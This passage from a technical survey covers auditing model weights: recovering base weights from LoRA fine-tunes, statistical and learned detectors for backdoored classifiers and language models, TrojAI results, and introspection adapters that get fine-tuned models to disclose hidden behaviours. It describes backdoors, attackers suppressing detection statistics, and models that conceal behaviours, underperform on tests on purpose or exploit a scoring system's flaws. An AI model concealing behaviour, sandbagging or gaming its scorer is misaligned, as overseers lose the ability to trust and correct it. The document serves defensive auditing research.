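If a developer doesn't name the base, the lineage tests can search for it among public models. If the base was never released, an auditor may still be able to reconstruct it from several of its LoRA fine-tunes. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, do this without data and without running any model. Their method starts with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as an estimate of the base. It then repeats two steps:

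1. Subtract the estimate from each fine-tuned matrix and keep only the strongest pieces of the result, up to the adapter's rank.
2. Remove those pieces from each fine-tuned matrix and take the average as the new estimate.

In a small example, the base matrix has 1, 1, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three fine-tunes each add a rank-1 change to it, giving diagonals of 4, 1, 1, then 1, 4, 1, then 1, 1, 4. The first estimate of the base is the average of the fine-tunes, with diagonal 2, 2, 2. Subtracting this estimate from the first fine-tune leaves 2, −1, −1, whose largest rank-1 component is 2, 0, 0. Subtracting that component from the fine-tune gives 2, 1, 1. The same steps give 1, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 2 for the other two fine-tunes, and averaging the three results gives a new estimate of 1.33 in every diagonal position. The next estimate is 1.11, and further rounds bring it closer to the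 true value of 1.

The method recovered the base weights of Mistral 7B from its fine-tunes in under five minutes on a computing cluster. With five fine-tunes of an image classifier, it recovered the original weights almost perfectly. It requires each fine-tune to differ from the base by a low-rank change to the weights, so it can't recover a base from full fine-tunes.

Without any base weights, the auditor can compare outputs instead, which means running the model. One method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for words that the fine-tuned model favours more than a reference does, and the reference can be the same model with a prompt about safety. Another approach has the fine-tuned model continue short, ordinary text openings, then ranks the continuations by how much more likely they are under that model than under a second one. In tests on 76 models with planted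 behaviours, the top-ranked continuations often revealed what the fine-tuning was for, and an unrelated second model worked nearly as well as the true base.

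## Screening for backdoors with weight statistics

Subtracting the base model leaves a list of directions that someone still has to interpret. A platform that hosts thousands of models needs something quicker, such as a suspicion score for each file. Researchers compute these scores by comparing parts of one model with each other or by training a classifier on models known to be clean or poisoned.

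### Why the target class can stand out

An image classifier's final layer has one row of weights per class. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the features from the layer before, plus a bias. Each training example changes every row:

change in row i = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, pᵢ is the network's probability for class i, and z is the feature vector. With η = 0.1, a probability of 0.1 for the labelled class and features (2, 1), the labelled class's row gains 0.1 × 0.9 × (2, 1) = (0.18, 0.09). For every other class, yᵢ − pᵢ is negative, so a row gains only from examples labelled with its class.

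To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds the trigger to pictures of every class and labels them all as the target class. Training then adds features from every class to the target's row of the final layer's weights, while each other row gets features only from its own class. ReLU features are never negative, so each addition raises the row's average weight or leaves it unchanged. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the target's average weight should be an outlier among the classes.

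They look for it with Dixon's Q test, a standard check for one outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose the average weights of five classes are 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.031. The gap between the two largest is 0.018 and the range is 0.021, so Q, their ratio, is 0.86. The critical value for five classes at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the auditor flags the model and suspects the fifth class.

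The critical value assumes that the averages in a clean model follow a bell curve, which nothing in training guarantees. Fields and colleagues therefore also used labelled models to choose thresholds, which moves the test from the weights-alone grade to the model-zoo grade. The models were 502 clean and 174 poisoned image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme. For triggers made of small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

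Results are less clear for photo-filter triggers, which change the whole image. At a false positive rate of 9%, the test misses 2% of these backdoors according to the article's text, but 16% according to its table of error rates.

In a more controlled experiment, Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 poisoned classifiers of German traffic signs, and Q separated the two groups perfectly. The signature appeared whether the target sign had 210 training images or 2,250, so it did not come from the target class simply having more examples. Among the TrojAI models, Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters, so lightly poisoned models are easier to miss.

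### Why the mark can be missing

The target's average can rise without becoming the largest. In an age classifier that Fields and colleagues examined, the attack raised the target's average and lowered the others, but the target's average had started unusually low, so the test missed it. In the example above, a target that began at −0.006 and rose by the same 0.018 would end at 0.012, in the middle of the other classes' averages.

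The argument also depends on the ReLU, which keeps features from being negative. If features can be negative, a row's weights can change a lot while their average stays the same. For example, adding 0.09 × (2, −2) changes the weights by 0.18 and −0.18, which cancel. The final features of most transformers can take either sign, so this can happen in them too.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in nine poisoned models that detected either defects or duplicated code. They didn't find it, even in models whose pre-trained weights had stayed frozen during poisoning, which should have pushed the change into the classification layer. Both tasks had only two classes, and Dixon's test can't detect an outlier between two values because the gap always equals the range and Q is always 1. An auditor has to compare the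 full distributions of the two rows instead, but this comparison didn't reveal the backdoor either.

Even in image classifiers with ReLUs, a backdoor doesn't always shift the average of the target class's weights. Yu and colleagues re-examined the signature across several architectures and attacks when they designed DFBScanner. In one ResNet18, the target's weights looked ordinary but its bias was the largest of any class. In other models, the average or median was unremarkable, but the upper quarter of the target's weights was higher than in any other row, or the lower tail was longer. Training only has to make triggered images score higher for the target than for any other class, which it can do by changing the weights, the bias or both.

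Attackers who know which statistic an auditor will use can often suppress it, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable (see the section on what can stay hidden).

### Later tests for image classifiers

DFBScanner handles this variety by computing several indicators for each class from the final layer's weights and biases. It compares the resulting scores with those of clean models and reports the most anomalous class as the likely target. It caught 97.2% of more than 5,000 poisoned image classifiers, which covered 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. It takes about a millisecond per model.

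If a platform screened 100,000 models, 100 of which had backdoors, these rates would give 97 correct detections and about 950 false alarms. About one in eleven flagged models would have a backdoor, so the flagged models would need closer inspection.

HTell, the companion method from Yu and colleagues, probes the last part of the network (its head) with random vectors. To choose suitable vectors, it passes a few images of random noise through the rest of the network and records the range of the features. If the features are never negative, HTell draws the vectors' values uniformly between 0 and 1, and if they take both signs, it draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. HTell caught 99.0% of more than 6,000 poisoned models, with a false positive rate of 2.1%. Because it runs the network on noise, it is data-free in a weaker sense than methods that only read the weight file.

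When the head is a single linear layer, its weights and biases are enough to calculate the average response without running the network. With 512 features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each feature averages 0.5, so a class's average score is 256 times its average weight, plus its bias. The five classes in the Dixon example, with biases of zero, would average 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3 and 7.9. Random probing with these features therefore measures much the same thing as Fields and colleagues did, but includes the bias. With probes centred on zero, the average score is just the bias, and any other sign of the backdoor must come from how widely the scores vary.

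Existing defences have had more difficulty with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used known triggers to locate the backdoor. They averaged the difference between the activations for triggered and ordinary versions of the same images, which gave one direction per layer. They picked the most representative direction and removed it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Across 33 models, the share of triggered images classified as the target class fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

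So these backdoors occupy a compact part of the weights, but finding that part this way requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that uses only the weights, meant for stealthy triggers such as WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, rather than for visible patches.

### Using every weight as a feature

Looking only at the final layer misses changes a backdoor made earlier in the network. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simple classifier could separate clean models from poisoned ones using weights from anywhere in the network.

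Huster and colleagues found that poisoned models in a set of TrojAI image classifiers did not have larger weights than clean ones, even though a small trigger has to produce a big effect. The average norms of the two groups overlapped so heavily that a threshold did no better than guessing. But the pattern of norms across layers did contain useful information. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, reached 64% accuracy when it received the norm of each tensor (one block of weights, such as a layer's matrix or its biases) separately.

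Their full method needs a collection of labelled models that share an architecture:

1. Treat each weight as one feature, so that the same position in every file is the same feature. Leave out tensors whose sizes differ between models.
2. If the models share a published starting point, subtract its weights. Then divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. If the models started from random weights instead, sort the values within each tensor.
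4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone and keep the 25 tensors that work best on held-out models. Within those, keep the 1,000 weights whose individual AUROC is furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up the 1,000 values with learned multipliers and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

Subtracting the base model's weights helps because of the scaling that follows. Fine-tuning may change weights by a hundredth of their usual size, so without the subtraction, the standard deviation would reflect almost only the base model. The subtraction alone can't make two groups easier to separate with a linear rule, because it moves every model by the same amount. On a set of question-answering models, leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.90.

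Sorting the values removes the effect of the hidden units' arbitrary order, because it keeps every value but discards its position. For example, the hand-computed network from the first section has hidden biases of 0 and −1, and a copy with its units swapped has −1 and 0. Both lists sort to −1, 0.

Sorting helped most in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest whose networks all started from random weights. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classified traffic signs. Models fine-tuned from a common base already have their units in matching positions, so sorting discards useful information. Sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned ResNets, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the whole competition round that included them.

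Such methods often go wrong at the selection in step 4. Suppose a network has 25 million weights, none of which carries any information about backdoors, and the collection has 20 clean and 20 poisoned models. If the weights vary independently, the best 1,000 will still have individual AUROCs above about 0.85, or below 0.15, by chance. A linear classifier with 1,000 features can also fit almost any labelling of 40 models perfectly. Its scores are therefore informative only on models that played no part in the selection.

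A linear classifier also counts each weight independently of the others. Learned readers such as Weight Oracles can use combinations of weights that a linear classifier can't, as can the frontier language models that have picked out poisoned models from raw weights.

### Results across the TrojAI rounds

The widest evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, competing teams received labelled models and submitted a detector, which the organisers ran on hidden models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), collects the results.

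The main alternative to weight analysis was trigger reconstruction, which runs the model repeatedly, adjusting an input pattern until it reliably produces the attacker's output. In the table, "weight statistics" refers to the method of a team that included Michael Mahoney, who co-developed the heavy-tail theory. The team computed means, norms, singular values and similar summaries of the weights and gave them to an ordinary classifier. The linear column gives results for the unsorted version of Huster and colleagues' method. All figures are AUROCs, and a dash means that Reese and colleagues list no result for that method.

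| Round | Models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malware in PDFs | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
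| 17 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19 | Language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis often matched trigger reconstruction and clearly beat it in round 11. It was also much faster. The weight-statistics team usually processed all the models in a round in under an hour, while older reconstruction methods needed about 50 hours for a single object detector. Newer reconstruction methods had cut that to several minutes per detector.

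The linear classifier did worst in round 13, where it was no better than guessing. A shortage of training models doesn't fully explain this, because the same method scored 0.97 in round 15, which also had about 40 per architecture. Round 10 used two architectures and one dataset, whereas round 13 used more architectures and several datasets. The team with the best reconstruction method pointed out that round 10's uniformity favoured trained classifiers. Their own method scored about the same in both rounds, presumably because it tests what a model does rather than how its weights compare with those of other models.

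Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The leading method in the language-model round, BAIT, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible planted response and checks whether the model then assigns unusually high probability to the tokens that follow, across many ordinary prompts. The models in that round had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the programme did not test larger ones.

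The perfect scores in round 19 also depended on strong backdoors. The organisers required each trigger to work more than 95% of the time. When they ran the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. In round 15, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a probability from a classifier, because an auditor can try it on the model. It isn't conclusive, since object detectors without backdoors often have some patch that fools them more than half the time. One of the TrojAI teams suggests screening models by their weights, then running trigger reconstruction on the suspicious ones. This is probably the best use of weight statistics, since they need little computation but don't reveal much about what the backdoor does.

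### Spare capacity

Reese and colleagues argue that a backdoor is easier to find in a network that needs all its capacity for its main task, because the backdoor has to disturb weights that are already in use. A large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, so the backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread over all of them.

The weight-statistics team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They warn that the decline could partly reflect the number of example models, because larger models give the classifier more features and it then needs more examples to avoid overfitting. Backdoors also seem easier to detect in some architectures than in others, regardless of model size.

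The evidence from task difficulty is mixed. Across six teams in round 11, detectors were right about 76% of the time on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on those with more, which fits the spare-capacity argument. In round 13, detectors were also less accurate on models that performed better on their own task (79%) than on those that performed worse (90%). But in round 10, detectors did better on the more accurate models (87%) than on the less accurate ones (79%). These figures also combine weight analysis with other kinds of detector. Spare capacity is a plausible reason for backdoors to be hard to see in large models, but the competition data doesn't establish it.

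### Detectors that did not transfer

The organisers also took detectors submitted for three early image classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) and ran each on the models from the other two. Most did much worse on these models than on those from their own round, although the task was the same. One team's round 3 entries did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 entries also did poorly on the other two rounds. The best exception was a team whose round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

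Moving a technique between kinds of model was even harder. A technique that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. These comparisons include trigger reconstruction, so weight analysis isn't the only approach that transfers poorly. But trained weight classifiers are especially likely to, because a weight position in one architecture usually has no counterpart in another.

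### Poisoned LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is convenient to screen because its file contains the weight difference, stored as two thin matrices, so the auditor doesn't need the base weights. The auditor should multiply the two matrices together before measuring anything, because doubling every entry of one and halving every entry of the other changes the statistics of both but doesn't change their product or the model. The singular values of the product are natural features for a detector.

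In 2026, Puertolas Merenciano et al. and Pitzalis et al. worked on detecting poisoned adapters from their weight statistics. The main weakness was that detection was worse on unseen attacks than on known ones.

Such a drop is not surprising, because a detector trained on one kind of attack learns to recognize the spectrum that attack produces, relative to the harmless adapters in the collection. If an adapter's product has singular values of 6, 1, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 36/39, or 92%, of the sum of the squared weights. By Zhong and Raghunathan's argument, a fixed trigger phrase repeated through the training data could produce this concentration, but so could a thousand harmless examples that all begin with the same instruction. An attack with many different triggers might produce a flatter spectrum that resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

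### What a trained classifier may have learned

The same problem affects every detector that learns from labelled models. The classifier uses whatever distinguishes clean models from poisoned ones, which may not be the backdoor. The people who build the collection can introduce other differences when they choose the learning rate, the length of training and which finished models to keep. In round 15, for instance, the organisers kept a poisoned model only if its backdoor worked well enough, a filter that could not apply to clean models.

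Suppose poisoned models need eight training epochs to pass that filter, while clean ones need five. A classifier could then reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting longer training. It would flag any clean model trained for eight epochs and miss any poisoned model trained for only five.

Training settings affected the accuracy of the TrojAI detectors. In round 10, they were right 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four passes over the training data and 75% of the time on the rest. Models with very low learning rates were also harder to classify. These differences are a reason to check whether any detector relied on the training settings, but they don't prove it, since the settings may also change how visible a backdoor is.

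The most direct check is sham poisoning. The organisers add the trigger to the training data of some clean models but keep the labels correct, and otherwise train these models exactly like the poisoned ones. A detector that flags them is detecting the training procedure or the trigger pattern rather than a backdoor. Some TrojAI rounds included spurious triggers of roughly this kind, and in round 10 they made no noticeable difference to detection accuracy.

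Matched pairs of clean and poisoned models give a stricter test of whether a weight classifier detects backdoors. Both models in a pair start from the same weights and train on examples in the same order for the same number of updates, so only the poisoning differs. It also helps to train a baseline classifier on only the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the final accuracy. If this baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.8, the same score from a weight classifier is not evidence that it detects backdoors.

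The test sets should also consist of whole groups of models held out from training, rather than a random selection. Huster and colleagues held out triggers in this way, using small networks that classified pictures of clothing. Their sorted classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when trained on models with one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and tested on models with another. That rules out memorising the trigger, but the same people had trained all the networks. A harder test would use models from a different organiser, with different training code. The TrojAI scores in the table don't include this control, because the hidden models in each round came from the same organisers as the models the teams trained on.

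## Training a second network to read weights

The backdoor classifiers in the previous section learned to answer one yes-or-no question about a weight file. Researchers have used the same approach to predict a network's accuracy, its training data and its training settings, and some of the newest readers answer questions in English. The recipe has four steps:

1. Train many networks and record the property of interest for each one. This is the model zoo.
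2. Choose a representation of the weights, such as summary statistics, a graph or a sequence of tokens.
3. Train a reader, often a metanetwork, to predict the recorded property from that representation.
4. Test the reader on networks from a different source.

Researchers skip the fourth step more often than any other. Without it, the reader network may score well only because it has learned the habits of whoever built the model zoo.

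### The first large zoos

For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four datasets. All had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but each had a random combination of learning rate, optimizer and other settings. They computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of each layer's weights and biases separately, which gave 56 numbers per network. They then used these numbers to predict test accuracy with a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The table shows the results on held-out networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

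| Input to the predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| All 4,970 weights | 0.970 |
| Statistics for each layer | 0.984 |
| Statistics for the whole network | 0.914 |
| Training settings | 0.934 |

Predictors did better with the layer statistics than with the full weights, even though the statistics are computed from those weights. One likely reason is that a predictor needs fewer examples when it has 56 inputs instead of 4,970. The statistics also stay the same when the hidden units are reordered.

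The scores are high partly because many of the networks learned nothing, and telling these failures from successes is much easier than ranking good networks. The most common accuracy in the CIFAR-10 collection was about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Among networks trained with two popular optimizers, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the rest.

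Unterthiner and colleagues also pointed out that an earlier zoo could give misleadingly good results. It contained three networks for each combination of settings, differing only in their random seed, and its builders did not keep each trio together when splitting the zoo into training and test networks. The gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less within a trio than across the zoo, so a reader could score well by matching a test network to a near-copy in its training set. To avoid this, the 120,000 networks have one seed per combination.

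In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues predicted networks' training settings from their weights. They trained 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets, randomly varying the optimizer, activation function, starting weights and other settings. For classifiers with a fixed architecture, a metanetwork given all 92,868 weights could identify the dataset and most other settings fairly accurately, but not the batch size. Another metanetwork handled varied architectures and received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the file, about 5% of a typical network. It still identified many settings well, and did best on the method used to choose the starting weights.

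These results make the warning about backdoor classifiers more serious, because even a small part of the file can reveal a difference in training settings between clean and poisoned models.

### Reading units in any order

A reader should give the same answer when someone reorders a network's hidden units, because the network still computes the same function. The hand-computed network from the first section has hidden biases of 0 and −1. Suppose a reader multiplies the first unit's bias by 3 and the second's by 1, then adds the results. It gets −1 for the original file and −3 after the two units swap places.

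Treating every unit alike solves this problem. For example, the reader could add up all the biases and, separately, all the outgoing weights. But these totals don't show which bias belongs with which outgoing weight. The last network in the table has the same totals as the original but outputs −3 instead of 0 when both inputs are on.

| Network | Unit 1: bias, outgoing weight | Unit 2: bias, outgoing weight | Total of biases | Total of outgoing weights | Sum of bias × outgoing weight |
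|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1 | −1, −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Units reordered | −1, −2 | 0, 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Only the outgoing weights exchanged | 0, −2 | −1, 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column fixes this by combining each unit's own weights before adding over units. The product used there also does not change under rescaling. In practice, the second network learns how to combine a unit's weights, but it must use the same rule for every unit.

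In a deeper network, reordering one hidden layer rearranges the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next, so adding up each layer immediately would lose the connections between layers. Equivariant layers avoid this by keeping a separate intermediate value for every weight. When the units are reordered, these values move with them but don't otherwise change. Averaging them at the end gives an answer that doesn't depend on the order. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reader of this kind works only for networks of one width and depth.

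Graph metanetworks accept networks of any size. They treat each unit as a node and each weight as a connection between two nodes. In each round, every node updates its value using a message from each neighbour, which is calculated from the neighbour's value and the weight between them. All nodes follow the same rules and have no numbering, so their order can't affect the result. In the hand-computed network, one round is enough for each hidden node to combine its bias with its outgoing weight.

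A third approach is to learn a compressed description of weights without labels. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained encoders to do this on populations of networks, then used the compressed versions to predict performance, training progress and settings. Only the final prediction requires labels, so the encoder can also learn from networks that have none. Encoders of this type are usually trained on copies of networks with their neurons shuffled, as Atkinson's reader was. This makes them less sensitive to the order of the neurons but doesn't guarantee the same answer for every order.

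### From small networks to large ones

Training a zoo of large networks is expensive. Ma and colleagues asked whether a reader could learn from narrow networks and then work on much wider ones. They began with a way to widen a network without changing its function. If each hidden unit in the hand-computed network becomes two identical units, each with half the original outgoing weight, the output stays the same. But the total of the biases goes from −1 to −2, so a reader that uses totals would give a different answer.

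The average bias is −0.5 in both the original network and the widened version, so Ma and colleagues replaced sums with averages. They also multiplied each weight by the number of units feeding into the same sum. The first unit's outgoing weight then gives 2 in both networks, as 1 × 2 in the original and 0.5 × 4 in the widened version. A further change made the weights enter the reader only through matrix multiplication, so that networks with similar functions would get similar predictions.

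They tested the reader on predicting the accuracy of image classifiers and on identifying a picture from the weights of a small network that reproduces it. Each change improved predictions for wider networks on every dataset. With all the changes, the scores stayed nearly constant on networks up to 42 times as wide as those in the zoo.

That result holds only if the target networks' learning rates and starting weights follow a scaling rule called maximal-update parameterization, which makes training proceed similarly at every width. When the target networks followed the default settings of PyTorch, a common software library, performance fell as width increased. A developer can choose the scaling rule in advance, but an outside auditor has to work with the suspect model as it is. The method also doesn't address networks with more layers than those in the zoo.

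In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) built the Universal Weight Encoder, a single reader for many architectures. A graph with one node per unit becomes unwieldy for large models, so they grouped all the coordinates that must be reordered in the same way. In a transformer, the whole residual stream forms one group because all the layers share it. A transformer with about 85 million parameters has 301 groups instead of about 84,000 nodes. A program works out the groups from the model's code, and the encoder passes information directly between the groups.

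To test the reader, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 image transformers, using 12 training recipes for each of 100 architectures. The recipes combined four amounts of data with three learning rates. The reader had to rank by average loss the 12 networks of an architecture it had never seen. It put about 90% of pairs in the right order (Kendall's τ = 0.80), compared with 77% for the best existing reader.

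Since the same 12 recipes appear in every architecture, a reader could get much of the ranking right by recognising the recipe. Holding out some recipes as well would make the test more convincing. The program also rejects models with rotary position embeddings, which most open language models now use. The reader did process GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, but only with random weights to test memory use, so that run doesn't show how well it predicts at that size.

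### Matching weights to training data

An auditor may want to know what data a network was trained on, especially if the developer's account is incomplete. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder for weights and another for samples of images to give a network and its training dataset similar vectors. Their two collections of networks contained 10,000 saved versions of a small image classifier, covering 20 datasets, and 1,000 versions of the larger ResNet-18, covering 10.

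Comparing a network with its nearest neighbours identified its training dataset 98% of the time, against 77% when the weight encoder was trained without the image samples. In the other direction, when the search started with images from one of the 20 datasets, the closest network in a collection of unseen models had been trained on that dataset 95% of the time. Each encoder handles only one architecture, and this test can only identify datasets already in the zoo.

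LoRA adapters are a more practical target because they are small and there are many of them. But different pairs of stored matrices, B and A, can represent the same adapter. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, where G is any invertible matrix, leaves the product BA unchanged. G can simply rescale the matrices, for example by doubling B and halving A. If the rank is above 1, G can also mix the columns of B, which makes the stored numbers look completely different.

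*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by taking the SVD of the product. It does this without writing out the full matrix, which made the step about 90 times faster in the paper's test. Each component of the SVD becomes one token containing its input direction, output direction and singular value, and a transformer processes the tokens.

W2T predicted how well adapters for the language model Llama-3.2 3B answered school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.29 points for an ordinary network that took the stored matrices as input. The table's AUROCs for reading the content of the training data are averages over many attributes.

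| What the adapters trained on | Ordinary network on stored matrices | W2T |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces with certain features | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Photographs of birds with certain traits | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Comments expressing certain emotions | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The ordinary network was no better than guessing. When Han and colleagues gave their own transformer the stored matrices without the SVD, its results on faces also dropped close to those of the simpler readers. Another reader, which handles the ambiguity inside its layers, scored almost the same as W2T on faces. So handling the ambiguity matters more than the exact design of the reader. But handling it isn't enough for text, since 0.61 on emotions is weak and hidden behaviours in a language model are probably subtler than emotional tone.

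### Answers in words

The readers described so far produce a number, a label or a match. Kabra and colleagues tried to get answers in ordinary language. Their Weight Oracles use Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read one-layer transformers that assign four-token sequences to ten classes. Each of these transformers has about 2,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings.

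A learned linear layer turns each row of a weight matrix, 8 or 16 numbers long, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the size that the language model, Qwen, uses for a token. A learned vector added to this one identifies the matrix that the row came from. The resulting row tokens, rather than a text version of the weights, go into the model along with a question.

Kabra and colleagues first checked whether a language model could calculate with such tokens. They trained it to multiply a matrix by a vector and pick the largest of the ten results. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the vectors identifying each matrix, it never learned the task.

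When the language model then had to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. It had learned to use the MLP's input and ignore the weights. A transformer adds the MLP's output to its input, so the input alone is enough to predict the right class 45.1% of the time.

To get around this, Kabra and colleagues split up the computation. The language model did one weight multiplication in each of five passes, and ordinary code did the steps in between. This method predicted the outputs of unseen trained transformers with 99.0% accuracy. Running the small transformer directly would be far simpler, but the experiment was useful because it showed that the language model could extract precise information from the row tokens and that its difficulty was in chaining several steps together.

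For auditing, they trained a reader on about 4,400 small transformers. Some were normal and others had deliberate faults, such as dead hidden units, added noise or enlarged attention matrices, but none had a backdoor. The reader learned to answer 17 set questions, such as whether the model has dead neurons, with short answers from a fixed list. To check a model for backdoors, they asked the reader 13 of these questions and combined the answers into a suspicion score. One clean model scored −55.5 and one backdoored model +93.5, but another backdoored model scored −56.5, so the reader missed it.

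The test used four kinds of backdoor, each triggered by a single token. The table compares the oracle's AUROC with those of two simple statistics. One is the overall size of the weights, and the other combines the size and singular values of the value and output matrices in the attention layer.

| Backdoor | Size of weights | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position, so its effect must pass through attention | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
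| The same, but trained to keep the simple statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position, which largely bypasses attention | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger in first position with a much weaker, less reliable effect | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

On an even mixture of the four attacks, the oracle's AUROC was 0.81. The 0.93 quoted in the first section comes from five separate runs with only the first kind of attack. The article's text gives the attention statistic 0.75 there but its table gives 0.93, so it is unclear whether the oracle beats it. The oracle never does very badly, whereas the attention statistic is useless against two of the four attacks.

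The claim that the oracle trained only on harmless faults also needs some qualification. In one of the faults, called a "dominant token", the network learned to assign a sequence to a particular class whenever a certain token appeared anywhere in it. This is very close to a backdoor, and Kabra and colleagues call it the closest thing to one in the training set. The result is therefore better evidence that a reader can generalize from one kind of shortcut to another than that it can find backdoors without having seen anything similar.

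It is also unclear whether the language model's knowledge of language helps. A simple classifier attached to its early layers already reached 0.88 on the first kind of backdoor, and Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller detector with no knowledge of language on the same faults for comparison. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73, though it raised the AUROC on first-position triggers to 0.97.

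The oracle is far from ready for real audits. Even on targets this small, it had the 20% false positive rate mentioned in the first section. It doesn't receive the embeddings, so it can't tell which token is the trigger. It also reads each matrix row as one token, so the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2 7B would take up about 1.4 million tokens, each compressing thousands of weights into 2,048 numbers.

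### Asking a model about its own changes

Two related methods get a fine-tuned model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) introduced the introspection adapter. Both methods run the suspect model and ask it questions, so neither reads weights without a forward pass. However, both use the recipe above, including the need for a model zoo.

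*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the common procedure. The researchers start with fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then train a single LoRA adapter that works with every version. When they add the adapter to one version and ask the model about unusual behaviour, the model should describe the behaviour that fine-tuning gave it. An auditor can later add the same adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same questions.

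According to Shenoy and colleagues, Diff Interpretation Tuning worked on narrow behaviours like those in its training set but not on unfamiliar ones. They used a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and several hundred fine-tuned versions with much more varied behaviours. They also added a second training stage that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

An investigating agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned to conceal their behaviours. The next-best tool in the same comparison reached 53%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be small.

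Other tests used models that were even less like those in the zoo. Nine models had learned a hidden behavior, complying with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed this compliance at least once for seven of them, but never the cipher, which had appeared only in the users' half of the training conversations. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of these habits, compared with two without it, but never the general aim of getting high scores from that system.

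False reports are the main problem. The adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set, especially when added to the unmodified base model. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of answers mentioned this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8% for models that did not do this. An auditor would need many answers and a comparison with harmless models before drawing any conclusion.

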